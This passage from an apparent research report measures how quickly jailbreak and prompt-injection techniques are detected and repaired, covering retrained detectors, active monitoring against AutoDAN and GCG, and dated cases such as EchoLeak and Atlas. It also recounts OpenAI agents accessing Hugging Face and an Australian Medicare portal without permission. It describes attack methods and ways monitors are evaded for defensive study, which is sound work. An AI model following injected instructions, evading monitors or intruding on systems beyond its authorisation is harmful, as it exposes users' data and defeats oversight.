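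The dataset also appears to contain few jailbreaks from new classes. A detector trained on one month of examples still caught about 19 in 20 jailbreaks nine months later, and those it caught count as variants by the earlier test.

### Weekly or monthly updates

An outdated detector can be retrained on recent prompts, but those prompts need labels. Piet and colleagues compared human labels for every prompt with self-labels, which the current detector assigns and the next version trains on as if they were correct. With weekly retraining, detectors trained on either kind of label caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector that was not retrained caught 95.8%.

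They also varied how often they retrained. This seems to be the closest that published research on AI attacks has come to a controlled comparison of weekly and monthly retraining. When the first detector was trained on a month of human labels, the interval made no difference. In the last month of data, detectors retrained on self-labels caught 99.7% on both the weekly and monthly schedules.

The interval appeared to matter when the first detector had only one week of human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the detectors caught these shares of jailbreaks:

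| Retraining interval | Self-labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Monthly | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |

Label quality mattered more than how often the detector was retrained. With monthly retraining, switching from self-labels to human labels gained 4.2 percentage points. Retraining weekly instead of monthly gained 1.7 points with self-labels and nothing with human labels. At a false positive rate of 1%, retraining on self-labels made the detector worse. It caught 97.5% when retrained weekly and 96.7% when retrained monthly, compared with 98.0% when left unchanged.

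Each figure in the table comes from a single run. Piet and colleagues repeated their main experiment ten times, and the unchanged detector had a margin of error of 2 points, so the gap of 1.7 points may be partly chance. But the retrained detectors in that experiment varied much less.

Monthly updates probably did so well because the attacks changed slowly. The unchanged detector lost a little over five points in nine months, or about 0.6 points a month, so a four-week-old detector had lost very little. If attacks changed ten times as fast, weekly updates would help more.

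The experiment varies how often a defender updates a detector, rather than how often testers look for attacks. It measures the share of jailbreaks caught and gives no time to detect. Self-labelling is particularly weak against new kinds of jailbreak, because if the detector mislabels one as harmless, the next version is trained to repeat the mistake, and retraining every week only makes that happen sooner. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that the method would perform poorly if an entirely new technique suddenly appeared.

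Self-labelling may also work less well in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rarer. One prompt in six in the dataset is a jailbreak. If the share in ordinary traffic were one in 10,000, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would label about ten harmless prompts as jailbreaks for every real one, and the next version would train on them all. Human labels would avoid this, but labelling a million prompts a day by hand is not feasible.

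### Judging a prompt by its effects

For new kinds of jailbreak, Piet and colleagues designed a second method, which they call active monitoring. It ignores what a prompt looks like and tests what it does:

1. A moderation program checks the model's reply. If the reply isn't harmful, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, and gets this right about 95% of the time.
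3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the surrounding text, each asking for a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small test model.
4. If the test model's replies contain at least five different types of harm, the system flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

The variety of harms matters in the last step because a long prompt may lead the test model to ignore each new request and answer the old one, which produces ten harmful replies of the same type. Replies of many types show that the text around the request can get the model to answer almost any request.

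At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring flagged 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful reply and 81.5% of all attempts. (The remaining 4.1% of successful jailbreaks is the miss rate, as the abstract says, but the paper's introduction mislabels it as the true positive rate.) On familiar jailbreaks, active monitoring missed more than the retrained detector, which missed 0.2% at the same false positive rate.

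Piet and colleagues suggest combining the methods, because active monitoring caught some of what the retrained detector missed. Of those misses, 57% had produced a harmful reply, and active monitoring caught 75% of that group. These percentages are less reliable than they seem, because a miss rate of 0.2% on a dataset of this size is only seven or eight prompts, and the 75% could be three catches out of four.

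A larger test used two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset, AutoDAN and GCG. Both search for a string of text that makes a model comply. Piet and colleagues combined 32 AutoDAN strings and 24 GCG strings with 50 harmful requests each, which gave 1,600 and 1,200 prompts:

| | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that produced a harmful reply | 77% | 74% |
| All prompts flagged by active monitoring | 40% | 59% |
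| All prompts flagged by the retrained detector | 9% | 12% |

This is good evidence that a monitor can detect an attack unlike anything in its training data. But the method can miss a jailbreak that works for only one request, and it would also miss one that works on the company's model but not on the test model. The invitation attack described earlier might never reach the second step, because an assistant can forward a user's calendar to a stranger without writing anything harmful. A monitor for prompt injection would have to check whether the assistant's actions served its user's request.

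Active monitoring also takes more computation than reading the prompt. When Piet and colleagues checked the WildChat prompts for hidden jailbreaks, the moderation program flagged about 6% of the replies as harmful. At that rate, a service with a million prompts a day would send 60,000 of them to the second step and generate about 600,000 test replies. A model with better safety training should produce fewer harmful replies.

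### Uses before the first flag

Estimating time to detection requires both the detection rate and the number of uses. If a monitor flags each use of a technique with probability q, independently of the others, the expected number of uses up to and including the first flag is 1/q. For AutoDAN, that is 2.5 uses with active monitoring and about 11 with the retrained detector. For GCG, the figures are 1.7 and about 8.

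A defender may have to wait longer than the average for a first flag. AutoDAN must be used 6 times for active monitoring to have a 95% chance of flagging it at least once, and 32 times for the retrained detector to have the same chance.

If attackers use the technique u times a day, the expected delay from the first use to the first flag is:

Delay = (1/q − 1) / u days

The 1 comes off because the monitor has its first chance at the moment of the first use. With the detection rates for AutoDAN, the delays are:

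| How often attackers use the technique | Active monitoring | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times a day | 22 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Once a day | 1.5 days | 10 days |
| Once a week | 10.5 days | 71 days |
| Once every 30 days | 45 days | 303 days |

Monitoring detects popular techniques sooner than rare ones. A test harness's chance of finding a technique doesn't depend on how often people use it, provided the harness can generate the attack. Monitoring may also get only one chance to catch an attacker who needs a single success. Active monitoring flagged 51% of the AutoDAN prompts that worked, so a single successful use had about a 49% chance of going unflagged.

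As with testing schedules, the misses may not be independent. Piet and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to the step that separates the request from the surrounding text, which has trouble with nonsensical strings. If that step fails on a string once, it will probably fail on it again, so an attacker could reuse the string indefinitely.

### Why a flag is not recognition

At a false positive rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless prompts a day gets 10,000 false flags a day. If attackers use the new technique 100 times a day and monitoring flags 40 of those uses, about one flag in 250 is real. Reviewing each day's flagged prompts at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, or a day's work for about 100 analysts.

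Suppose the company has one analyst, who reads 100 flags a day chosen at random, and attackers use the technique five times a day. The monitor flags two of those uses, and the first flag arrives about seven hours after the first use. A company that measures detection time to the first flag would report seven hours. But the analyst reads only 1% of the flags, so it takes about 50 days on average to reach one for the new technique. The analyst must then recognize that the technique is new and not another copy of a familiar jailbreak.

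A stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would reduce false flags to 1,000 a day. The same analyst would then reach a real attack in about five days if the monitor still flagged two uses of the technique a day, though it would probably flag fewer. Some false flags are easy to dismiss, such as one that Piet and colleagues traced to a request to shorten the online profile of an "amateur shark wrestler". Others come from harmful requests that the model answered without any jailbreak, and these take longer to distinguish from real jailbreaks.

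The 1% false positive rate may not hold either. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal workings, warns that a threshold set on a curated collection of harmless prompts can produce a very different false positive rate on real users' traffic. JailbreaksOverTime avoids the worst of this because its harmless prompts come from real users. But users of a 2023 chatbot may write differently from customers of a bank or a software company, so a company would have to measure the rate on its own traffic.

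Comparing two monitors can help an analyst decide what to read first. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that checks both the prompt and the reply. When only the reply check catches a jailbreak, the system stores the prompt as a candidate for its collection of known attacks. The analyst can then skip jailbreaks that the prompt check already recognises, but may still have to read thousands of harmless prompts that only the reply check flagged.

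### Noticing that the attacks have changed

The results from JailbreaksOverTime are probably optimistic for current systems. The data are almost three years old and cover only reusable jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and sent in a single message. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 published defences they studied with adaptive attacks, which suggests that this assumption matters a great deal.

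Research from 2026 has begun to measure the delay itself. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, ask how many attack prompts a monitor must see before it can tell that they come from an unfamiliar method. Their monitor reads the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. For each known attack method k, it calculates a value pₖ, roughly the share of that method's past prompts that were at least as unusual as the new one. It then combines the last ten prompts:

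C = minimum over k of the average of −log pₖ

A high average means that method k explains the recent prompts badly. C is the minimum of these averages, so it is high only if no known method explains the prompts well. The monitor raises an alarm when C stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. This alarm is closer to recognition than an ordinary flag is, because it signals a new source of attacks instead of one more bad prompt.

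Qian and colleagues tested this on 11 attack methods and four models, hiding one method at a time. In streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the hidden method halfway through, the monitor raised an alarm after the switch in 46% of streams, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream did so in 65%. Neither version raised an alarm in any of the 1,835 streams that contained only one known method.

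The delays come from shorter streams, with 40 prompts after the change:

| Monitor | New methods detected | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Last ten prompts | 47% | 8.9 prompts |
| Whole stream | 69% | 12.2 prompts |

The monitor with the shorter average delay detected fewer methods. Qian and colleagues warn that the averages cover only the streams in which the monitor detected the method. This monitor missed more than half of the methods, so its median delay over all streams was more than 40 prompts.

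The monitor was worst at detecting methods that resembled a known one. Missing these may not matter if the existing defences also stop them, since they would then be variants of the known method. But an old defence may still fail against a new method, even if the model's internal numbers differ only slightly between the new method and the known one.

The streams also contain only attack prompts. In real use, another detector would first have to separate these from harmless traffic, and it might discard the new method's prompts. Real traffic also mixes attacks that use different methods. When the hidden method alternated with known ones every 12 prompts, the version that reads the last ten prompts raised an alarm in 45% of the hidden method's segments. When they alternated every three prompts, the share fell to 8%, although 61% of the streams still set off an alarm at some point. Qian and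 colleagues did not test an attacker who could watch the monitor and change methods to avoid it.

A monitor can also pool evidence across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor on simulated traffic in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. It caught misuse spread over many accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, counted in the attacker's turns.

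### Monitors in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that monitors a deployed guardrail's live traffic for new forms of jailbreak and for kinds of harm the guardrail doesn't cover. Each confirmed case triggers an update, and the paper covers six of these. Updating this way avoids the wait for a weekly or monthly cycle, but it doesn't shorten the wait for confirmation, which was 50 days in the example of the overworked analyst.

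A company also needs records to work out how long it took to notice a new technique. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), a position paper, argues that applications built on language models lack the dedicated monitoring tools that ordinary computers have, and calls for audit logs that link each type of attack to the traces it leaves.

No published study seems to report how long a new technique is in use before it is recognized in a current commercial assistant's live traffic. Better data are starting to appear. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 30,552 distinct prompt injections from production traffic between September 2025 and September 2026, each with the earliest date it was observed. Researchers could train a detector on the attacks up to a chosen date and test it on later ones, as Piet and colleagues did with jailbreaks. For some injections, however,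 the date is when a classifier flagged the page, so an attack that went unnoticed for a month would appear new on the day it was detected.

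## How long did detection and repair take in documented cases?

Companies, researchers and journalists have given dates for parts of several real cases. Their accounts usually omit either when the weakness began or when somebody found it, so they show more about repair times than detection times.

### Five attacks on AI systems

A question mark stands for a missing date.

| Case | Vulnerable from | First noticed | Repair | Made public | Who noticed first |
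|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | ? | January 2025, day ? | First attempt April 2025, final repair May 2025, days ? | 11 June 2025 | Outside researchers |
| Early demonstrations against Atlas | 21 October 2025 | By 23 October 2025 | ? | By 23 October 2025 | Outside users |
| New class of prompt injection against Atlas | ? | ? | By 22 December 2025, day ? | 22 December 2025 | OpenAI's harness |
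| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | ? | ? | By 15 June 2026, day ? | By 15 June 2026 | Outside researchers |
| Second Copilot flaw of 2026 | ? | ? | August 2026, day ? | By 18 August 2026 | Outside researchers |

Only the early Atlas demonstrations have a calculable detection latency, at most two days from release. Outsiders noticed first in four of the five cases, but outside researchers publish their findings far more often than companies publish what they find with their harnesses.

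### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other Office programs. An attacker could use it to steal a user's data by sending an email with hidden instructions, even if the user clicked on nothing. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that researchers at the startup Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft. Microsoft tried to repair it in April but found further problems in May.

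Information Security Buzz dates the final repair to May. The exact days aren't available, so the time from discovery to repair could be between 90 and 150 days. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, put it at five months and called that "on the (very) high side".

Nobody can calculate the detection latency from these dates, because they don't include the date of the release that introduced the flaw. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. If that is right, EchoLeak would not count toward an ordinary mean time to detect, even though the flaw stayed open for months after Microsoft knew about it.

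The Aim researchers spent about three months learning how Copilot works internally. They were studying the whole product, so the three months isn't a measure of how long it takes to find one flaw, and Microsoft's own testers would presumably already know much of what the researchers had to learn. But an outside team hired for ten days each quarter could easily run out of time before it understood the system well enough to find a similar flaw.

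Gruss attributes part of the delay in repair to the novelty of the attack, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. A new class of attack may therefore be slow both to detect and to repair because nobody at the company is used to looking for it. A nightly harness doesn't remove the delay in repair unless the people who read its findings already know which engineers to call.

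### Two more Copilot flaws

The security firm Varonis found two further flaws in Copilot in 2026. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), a 15 June entry in its AI incident monitor, describes how an attacker could use a specially written link to steal emails and authentication codes. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), from 18 August, describes another attack through a link, which also affected the personal version of Copilot. Both summaries are AI-generated, so their details may be inaccurate.

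Microsoft repaired both flaws, but the repair times are unknown without the dates of Varonis's reports. Those dates would also help show whether the August flaw was new. Both attacks combine a link with prompt injection, so the later one could be a variant that the first repair failed to stop. It could equally be a separate weakness that Varonis reported before Microsoft finished repairing SearchLeak.

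According to the August entry, Copilot's answers to questions revealed the flaw. A test harness could run such questions every night, but only if someone had thought to ask the assistant about its own weaknesses.

### Atlas

OpenAI released its Atlas browser on Tuesday 21 October 2025. Nolan (2025) reports in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* that several people had posted successful prompt injections on social media by Thursday. In one demonstration, the agent clicked a button on a web page that put a malicious link on the user's clipboard. If the user later pasted the link into the browser, it could lead to a page that stole login details.

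These attacks were new to Atlas, but OpenAI already knew about prompt injection. At the launch, Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, called it an unsolved problem and said OpenAI had tested the browser extensively and built systems to block attack campaigns quickly. Within hours of the launch, Brave, which makes a rival browser, also published an account of attacks on AI browsers, including some it had already found in other products. The demonstrations therefore show how quickly outsiders found working attacks on a new product, but provide little evidence of how long it takes to find a new class of attack.

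On 22 December, 62 days after the release, OpenAI announced that it had "recently shipped" an update prompted by a class of attacks its automated attacker had discovered. It didn't give the date of either the discovery or the update. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* attributes the claim about the harness to OpenAI, so it isn't independent confirmation.

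The 62 days can't be treated as OpenAI's response time to the October demonstrations. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, discusses both the demonstrations and OpenAI's automated attacker, but doesn't link the attacker's discoveries to the techniques that outsiders had shown. OpenAI said its attacker had found some strategies that didn't appear in outside reports.

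If Atlas was vulnerable to the new class of attack from its release, and the update closed the weakness, the public was exposed for at most 62 days. The dates don't show when the harness found the attack, which could have been on any of those days or even before the launch. Exposure may also have lasted longer than 62 days, because the update included a retrained model, and retraining usually makes an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out.

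OpenAI published one example of what its attacker could do, in which an email in the user's inbox contained instructions to resign. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that automated testing can catch "obvious failures" but leaves the underlying problem in place. The resignation attack is hardly an obvious failure, so he may underestimate what the harness can find. His wider argument, that an agent needs clearer limits on what it may do and whose instructions it follows, doesn't depend on how much the harness can find.

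### Two incidents with several clocks

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. These were not attacks on AI systems, so they can't show how fast anyone detects a new jailbreak or prompt injection. But their timelines are unusually complete, and they show how much a detection time depends on which events it is measured between.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare statistics portal |
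|---|---|---|
| Access began | 8 or 9 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Access ended | 13 July | ? |
| Victim noticed | Week of 13 July, day ? | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI noticed | Alert on 19 July, traced on 20 July | By 12 August, day ? |
| OpenAI told the victim | ? | 10 September |
| Repair | By 16 July, day ? | ? |
| Made public | 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |
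| Who noticed first | The victim's monitor | OpenAI's review of past activity |

According to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began on 8 July and peaked from 11 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face's own account starts a day later (summarised in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

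Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged it first. If the week began on Monday, detection came four to seven days after 9 July. The intruder had moved through several systems over the weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that an earlier signal may have gone unread for a time.

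OpenAI took longer to find out that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to its agents the next day. This was 12 days after the attack began, nine days after its peak began and seven days after it ended. Counting from May, when the events that led up to the attack began, gives between 50 and 80 days.

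OpenAI acknowledged that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. Nobody had yet recognised those signals as evidence, as with the logged network command in MITRE's example.

The Medicare case has an even wider spread. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the incident in a review of its models' past behaviour, which it started after the attack on Hugging Face. The review covered billions of test and training runs. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Counting in Australian time from 19 June, the possible latencies are:

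| Stop event | Date | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had recorded the incident | 12 August | at most 54 |
| OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security team saw the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The prime minister's office learned of it | 19 September | 92 |
| The government announced it | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI could say it detected the incident within 54 days, but the agency didn't know about it for 84. The 12 August record gives only the latest possible date of detection. If OpenAI had noticed the incident on 1 August, it would have taken 43 days to detect it and another 40 days, rather than 29, to tell the agency.

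The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. at an address for security tips from the public. The agency checked that inbox daily but did not see the message until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. It began validating the report on Monday 14 September, after the weekend. Even with daily checks, it can take several days to turn a report into a usable finding.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems had not detected the access. Without OpenAI's email, the agency might still not know about it.

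### Exposure is detection time plus repair time

Users remain exposed until a repair reaches them. If both clocks follow the same weakness, then:

Exposure = detection latency + repair time

Detection latency here runs from the day the system becomes vulnerable to the day somebody who can act has a usable report. Repair time runs from then until users have a working repair. In the earlier example, the quarterly exercise took 82.25 days on average to detect a technique and the daily harness took 22.5. The benefit to users depends on what happens next:

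| Repair time | Exposure with quarterly exercise | Exposure with daily harness | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 84.25 days | 24.5 days | 71% |
| 30 days | 112.25 days | 52.5 days | 53% |
| 120 days | 202.25 days | 142.5 days | 30% |

The two-day repair time is about what Google needs for an ordinary Chrome bug, and the 120-day repair time is in the middle of the possible range for EchoLeak. The harness saves almost 60 days in every row, but most of the exposure remains when repairs are slow. A company that takes 120 days to repair a weakness could save about as much time by halving its repair time as by replacing the quarterly exercise with the harness.

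Not every day of exposure does harm, since an attacker also has to know the technique. Counted from the first successful attack, detection latency can be negative, and the time during which attackers can use the technique is:

Days open to attackers = the larger of 0 and (detection latency + repair time)

In the invitation example, testers who found the attack on 24 February were 20 days ahead of the first success. A ten-day repair would have prevented that success, while a 30-day repair would have left the attack working for ten days. OpenAI claims to find strategies before they appear in real attacks, but this helps users only if the repairs also arrive early.

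Attackers may first learn of an attack when it is published. Aim didn't publish EchoLeak until Microsoft had finished its repair, which kept the details from most attackers during those months. The delay also kept other companies with similar products from learning of the technique until June. People posted their Atlas demonstrations within two days of the launch, so any attacker could copy them before OpenAI had much time to respond.

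### How much one example helps a defence

A company can shorten the repair by blocking attacks similar to the one it has found while engineers work on the underlying weakness. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how many examples such a defence needs, using six jailbreak strategies and three language models, including GPT-4o.

For each strategy, they took one or more successful jailbreaks and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations, each asking for a different harmful thing in the same style. They used the originals and imitations to build five kinds of defence. The most effective was a retrained classifier that screens prompts before the main model answers them.

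Retrained after one example of each strategy, the classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same form by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. For one strategy, the classifier learned from requests written in a Caesar cipher or as ASCII codes, and the altered version used Morse code. The share of harmless prompts that the system refused rose only slightly.

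Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the classifier trained on many copies of the single example, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the original and altered forms. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time.

Another defence used fixed text patterns, which a language model wrote and refined. It reduced attacks of the same form more than 15-fold, but did much worse than the classifier on altered versions. Google's pattern-based quick fixes for Workspace may have the same weakness.

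The altered versions were a fairly gentle test because Peng and colleagues chose them in advance, so nobody was trying to get past the retrained classifier. They warn that attackers who know the method might design attacks around it, as Nasr and colleagues later did with other defences. A persistent attacker could also still succeed after a 15-fold reduction. If an attack's success rate falls from 60% to 4%, 17 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success.

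OpenAI and Google have since built similar steps into their defences. OpenAI calls its work on Atlas a "rapid response loop". Neither company has published the time from the first example of an attack to a repair that reached users.

*Rapid Response* doesn't supply that figure either, because it measures speed in examples, not hours. It also assumes that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has replied. Peng and colleagues treat timely identification and timely response as separate conditions for the method to work in practice, but their experiment tests only how well a defence responds once it has the examples.

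More examples generally improved the defences, but the delay in collecting them can outweigh the benefit. Suppose attackers use a new technique once a week and a monitor flags 40% of uses, the rate for active monitoring on AutoDAN. On average, the first flag would come 10.5 days after the first use, and four more would take another ten weeks. A company would do better to retrain on the first confirmed example and again when others arrive.

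This approach suits attacks that each do little damage, or that need many exchanges to do serious damage. Peng and colleagues caution that it may be inadequate where a single reply could cause substantial harm, because the defence learns from an attack that has already succeeded. In those cases, a tester has to supply the first example.

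## Why do average detection times mislead, and what would a fair comparison need?

A mean time to detect leaves out every technique the defender hasn't found. Better detection can therefore raise the reported average, because techniques that went unnoticed for a long time are now counted.

### Six techniques found and two still missing

Suppose eight new classes of attack technique work on a company's assistant. The company's test harness finds six of them, after 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 60 days. The company knows about the other two only because outside researchers reported them. It keeps running the harness against an unrepaired copy of the assistant to see whether the harness would ever find them. When the company analyzes the data, the harness has run for 120 days without finding one and 200 days without finding the other.

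The six detected techniques took 108 days in total, so the reported mean is 18 days. The other two have no detection date and drop out. They are censored observations, which means that the company knows only a lower bound on their latency. If it counts them at their lower bounds, the mean is:

(108 + 120 + 200) / 8 = 53.5 days

The true mean over all eight is at least that, and it has no finite value if the harness never finds one of them.

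Now suppose the harness finds one of the two missing techniques on day 300. The reported mean more than triples, to about 58 days (408 / 7). A manager who saw only the averages would probably think the harness had got worse, even though it had found seven techniques instead of six.

The average detection time also depends on how long a company follows each technique. If a harness has a 1% chance each day of finding a given technique, it will take 100 days on average to find one. If the company follows each technique for only 90 days, the harness will find about 60% of them, in 39 days on average. If the company follows each one for a year, the same harness will find 97%, in 90 days on average. New testing programmes therefore tend to report shorter detection times than old ones.

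### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some of the patients are still alive. Their standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction to these methods, describes as a product of probabilities. Applied to detection, the share of techniques still undetected after time tⱼ is:

S(tⱼ) = S(tⱼ₋₁) × (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ)

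Here dⱼ is the number of techniques detected at time tⱼ, and nⱼ is the number that were under observation and still undetected just before it. The share starts at 100%. For the eight techniques, the calculation is:

| Day | Undetected just before | Multiply by | Share still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 7 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 8 | 6 | 5/6 | 62.5% |
| 12 | 5 | 4/5 | 50% |
| 20 | 4 | 3/4 | 37.5% |
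| 60 | 3 | 2/3 | 25% |

*Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)* (Lira, Antunes-Foschini and Rocha, 2020) defines median survival as the time within which the event occurs in half of the participants, which here is 12 days. The median stays at 12 days if the harness finds a seventh technique on day 300, because that technique is undetected on day 12 whether or not the harness finds it later.

The company could have found this median by sorting the eight cases and counting, because it followed all of them for longer than 60 days. The method is more useful when some techniques are recent. Suppose a ninth technique appeared ten days before the company read the data, and the harness hasn't found it. The calculation counts it as undetected on days 3, 5 and 8, then drops it after day 10. The share still undetected is 67% after day 8, 53% after day 12 and 40% after day 20, so the median is 20 days.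 Leaving the ninth technique out, or treating it as detected on day 10, would give 12 days. One recent technique can therefore move the median from 12 days to 20, which also shows how uncertain a median of nine cases is.

The same method works for computer programs. *Too much information*, a study of programs that solve logical formulas, used it because waiting for every run to finish would have taken too much computing time.

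The estimate assumes that techniques that leave observation early are no easier or harder to find than those that stay. A company breaks this assumption if it stops testing for a technique because the harness seems unable to find it. Repairs to the live system can also break it, because a repair ends the observation and engineers may fix the obvious weaknesses first.

A median also describes only the easier half of the techniques. In the example, the median would be 12 days whether the harness found the last two techniques on day 61 or never found them. If the harness misses more than half of the techniques, the median is known only to exceed the follow-up period. Reports should therefore always give the share of techniques still undetected next to the median.

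### Techniques nobody knows about

The Kaplan–Meier estimate needs a complete list of techniques, including those the harness missed. No company has such a list for its own product. Without the outside researchers, the company in the example would have known about six techniques, and its detection rate would have looked like 100%.

Evaluators can estimate how many attack classes remain unfound by comparing two searches, as biologists do when they catch, mark and release animals to estimate a population. Suppose human testers find 10 classes and the harness finds 12, with six on both lists. The testers found half of the harness's classes. If they are equally likely to find any class, they found about half of all classes, so there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different classes, so both methods missed about four. This estimate is too low if people and programs tend to miss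 the same techniques, which is probably the case because some techniques are hard for both to find.

Unknown techniques also make old figures unreliable. If a researcher discovers in 2027 that an attack worked throughout 2026, the company has to revise its average for 2026. Recent years look better than they should because outsiders have had less time to find the attacks the company missed.

### Skewed delays and small numbers

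Even when the defender finds every technique, one long delay can raise the mean, and the average that users experience can be longer still. In an example from Brooker (2026) about service outages, the median outage lasts 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts ten hours or more. The operator's mean is just over an hour, but the mean customers experience is around six hours, because a long outage affects many more of them than a short one does.

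Undetected attacks affect users in the same way as detected ones. Suppose attackers use each of the eight techniques equally often until the harness finds it. The six techniques it found have a simple mean latency of 18 days, but weighting each technique by its number of attacks raises the mean to 39 days. Including the two techniques it missed raises the weighted mean to at least 137 days.

Skewed delays can also make averages appear to show a trend when the true mean hasn't changed. In *MTTR*, the software engineer who blogs as lorin (2024) simulated repair times for 25 incidents a month, with the true mean fixed at 15 minutes. In the first 12 months, the monthly average seemed to worsen in the third month, improve steadily until the eighth, and get much worse in the twelfth. It was below the true mean for the first 11 months because the rare, very long incidents hadn't happened yet. The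 simulation uses an extreme distribution, with infinite variance, and lorin offers no evidence that real incidents follow it.

Even with a milder distribution, the average varies a lot by chance. Suppose a company detects ten new classes of attack a year, and each undetected class has the same chance of being detected on any given day. If the testing stays the same for two years, one year's mean detection time will be at least one and a half times the other's more than a third of the time.

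The best-known study of this problem is *Incident Metrics in SRE* (Davidovič, 2021), which used real incident data to test whether mean times to recovery can show that an improvement worked. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) Davidovič, who worked on this at Google, had records from three companies. They had 173, 103 and 609 incidents in 2019, according to *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022). He repeatedly drew two random groups of incidents, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the two means.

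Davidovič simulated a real improvement, but the mean still came out worse in 38% of simulations for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third, which had by far the most incidents. Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes these results. He also ran simulations in which nothing changed, and many of them seemed to show that recovery had become much faster or slower. He concludes that such statistics are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis".

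His simulations concern recovery from outages, so they don't give an error rate for detecting AI attacks. The problem is probably worse for detection, because even the smallest of the three companies had about 100 incidents in a year, while a company might meet only ten new classes of attack.

Opinions differ on what to do about it. Nash, a researcher who collected 1,856 public incident reports in the Verica Open Incident Database, calls duration "shallow data" and recommends studying incidents in depth. In Dark Reading, she warns that mean repair times can create false confidence or needless concern. An analyst with experience of security incidents, jabenninghoff, in *Measuring Incident Duration*, thinks it is a mistake to give up on measurement and asks how many incidents a company would need. The analysis uses simulated incidents based on one of Davidovič's companies, and compares the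 logarithms of their durations so that one extreme case counts for less:

| True reduction in duration | Incidents in each group | Simulations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

A reasonable number of cases is therefore enough to detect a large improvement, but not to measure its size precisely. With 100 incidents in each group, estimates of a true 50% reduction ranged from 7% to 74%. With ten in each group, the same test would detect a 50% reduction only about one time in five.

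### Quarterly detection dates

A quarterly exercise can produce findings on only a few dates each year, so one result can shift its median detection time by months. Suppose a company releases a version with eleven weaknesses on 1 January and holds exercises on 31 March and 30 June. Ignoring reporting time, each weakness takes either 89 or 180 days to detect. If the testers find six weaknesses in March and the rest in June, the median is 89 days. If they find five in March, it is 180 days, although their ability has hardly changed. With a daily harness, finding one weakness earlier or later would usually move the median much less.

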